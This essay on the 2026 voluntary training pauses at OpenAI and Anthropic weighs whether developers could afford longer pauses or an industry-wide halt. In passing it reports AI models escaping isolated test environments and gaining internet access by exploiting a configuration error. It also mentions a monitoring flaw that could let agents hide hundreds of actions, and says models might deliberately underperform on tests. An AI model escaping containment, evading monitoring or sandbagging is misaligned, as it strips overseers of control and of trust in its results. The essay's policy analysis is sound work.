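The voluntary pauses of 2026 show that developers can stop some of their work without collapsing. OpenAI paused some work in August after an unreleased model escaped its isolated test environment. In September, the company stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

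Anthropic told investors in its October filing that it had delayed training a new frontier model by more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had also suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training. Four of its models had reached real computer systems during tests because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet.

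At least one of the pauses produced useful safety work. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, could have let attackers run their own code on other people's systems.

The pauses are much weaker evidence of whether a developer could afford a lasting duty. An 11-day pause is about 3% of a year, and a one-month delay is about 8%. The companies chose when to stop, kept selling their existing models, and had particular security problems to fix. Similarly, closing a factory for a month's maintenance doesn't show that it could close for three years while engineers looked for a safer process.

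The financial effects may also take time to appear, since a delay in training affects sales only from the date the new model would have been ready. Anthropic's third-quarter growth therefore cannot show that its delay cost little. The company warned investors that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. A regulator should ask what each pause cost, how many customers left, and how much of the idle computing power the company used for something else. These figures would be better evidence than the warning or the company's survival.

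The decision to restart matters as much as the decision to stop. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed.

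### Whether a careless rival would take over

The most common argument against one company pausing alone is that a less careful developer will take the lead. The strength of this argument depends on how long the pause lasts and how far behind the rival is. A developer that is six months ahead would still be five months ahead after a one-month pause, but would be six months behind after a one-year pause. The argument is therefore weak against a short pause but persuasive against a long one.

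Even these figures may overstate the effect. A rival that learns from the leader's products will slow down when the leader stops releasing them. But a pause could also drive away the leader's researchers and speed up the rival.

Open models need separate treatment because anyone can download and modify them, and their developers cannot take them back. If the best open models are eight months behind the best closed ones, a company that withholds a dangerous ability may delay its spread by only about eight months. That delay can still be very valuable. When OpenAI's agents found the flaw in Brotli, the tool's developers released a corrected version. If a withheld model could find thousands of similar flaws, eight months would give other software developers time to fix many of them before criminals had the same ability.

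A careful developer may also claim that it reduces the total danger by staying at the frontier, where it can study the most capable models and influence its rivals. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle used in other industries that a new risk can be acceptable if equal or greater reductions elsewhere offset it. But the developer would need to show that the reductions are real. Collman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had not, to their knowledge, published an estimate of the risk it creates and the risk it prevents. Without such an estimate, outsiders have little reason to accept the claim from a company that profits from it.

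Koessler and colleagues warn that each developer could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Coordination would address this problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development of advanced models. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. This is consistent with the argument about competitors, but it lets the least willing developer decide whether anyone slows down. A law could prevent that within one country. It could also require foreign developers to meet the same standard before selling their models there, though it could not stop them from training models elsewhere.

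### The case for a halt and the case against slowing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants governments to agree to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Collman and colleagues, writing for themselves in a series that MIRI publishes, give some of the best arguments for stopping. Bridge builders can estimate in advance the most damage a collapse could do, whereas AI developers talk about human extinction but cannot list all the ways it might happen. Their tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and a capable model might deliberately do badly on a test.

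None of the five company policies that Collman and colleagues reviewed stated how much risk was acceptable or provided a way to estimate it. They argue that developers have a strong incentive not to estimate the risk, because an honest figure might frighten investors and persuade governments to stop them. Anthropic has since begun explaining in its risk reports whether each model's benefits justify its risks, but the criticism still applies to any developer that cannot say how much risk it is willing to create.

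If the danger is as high as they believe, even the cost-benefit rule supports a halt. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people means 800 million expected deaths, which regulators would value at $8,000tn. That is more than 5,000 times Anthropic's market value in late October. The gross disproportion and safe-level rules would also require a halt. Only the feasibility rule might not, because a halt could end the industry, and so the rule would be most lenient when the danger was greatest.

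A narrower halt that banned only the training of more powerful models might pass even that test. Developers could keep selling their existing models and would no longer have to pay for the next generation. Many investors would lose money, and some companies might fail because of their computing contracts, but an industry could survive.

This case is weakest on the probability of disaster. Collman and colleagues write that superintelligence would most likely end in disaster given current understanding, and that nobody should need a formal assessment to see this. They ask developers to publish their estimates but do not calculate their own. Their criticism shows that developers have not proved their work safe, which is enough to support a halt if the burden of proof is on the developer, but it does not show that disaster is likely.

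The best argument against slowing AI development is that delay could also lead to deaths. If advanced AI would speed up medical research enough to prevent a million deaths a year, each year of delay would lead to a million deaths. A one-year halt would then prevent more deaths than it caused only if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks the danger is far smaller than that has a serious moral reason to oppose a halt, apart from any concern for the industry's profits.

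The usual measures might leave out much of this loss. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenue to estimate an activity's benefits to society. They point out that AI's revenue might not reflect its most valuable results, such as fundamental scientific discoveries. A regulator who counted only lost sales could therefore greatly underestimate the loss from a halt.

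But the benefits have to be extremely large to outweigh a high probability of extinction. A 20-year halt in the same example would result in 20 million deaths, so it would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.25 percentage points (1 in 400). For someone who puts that chance at 10%, the halt would be worthwhile if it removed one-fortieth of the risk. The two sides could therefore agree about the medical benefits and still disagree about the halt because they estimate the risk of extinction differently.

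Opponents also argue that researchers need capable models to make AI safer. OpenAI's search for flaws in its own defences supports this argument, since AI agents did much of the work. But the agents did this while the company had paused training of its most capable models. The example is a good reason to let researchers keep using existing models during a halt, but a much weaker reason to train stronger ones.

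A halt would also have to apply to nearly everyone who could train such models, including governments working in secret. If only cautious countries stopped, others could overtake them, just as competitors could overtake a company that paused for a year with a six-month lead. Someone would also have to decide when to resume. OpenAI made that decision for itself in October, but a government that halted the whole industry would have to assign it to someone who did not profit from restarting.
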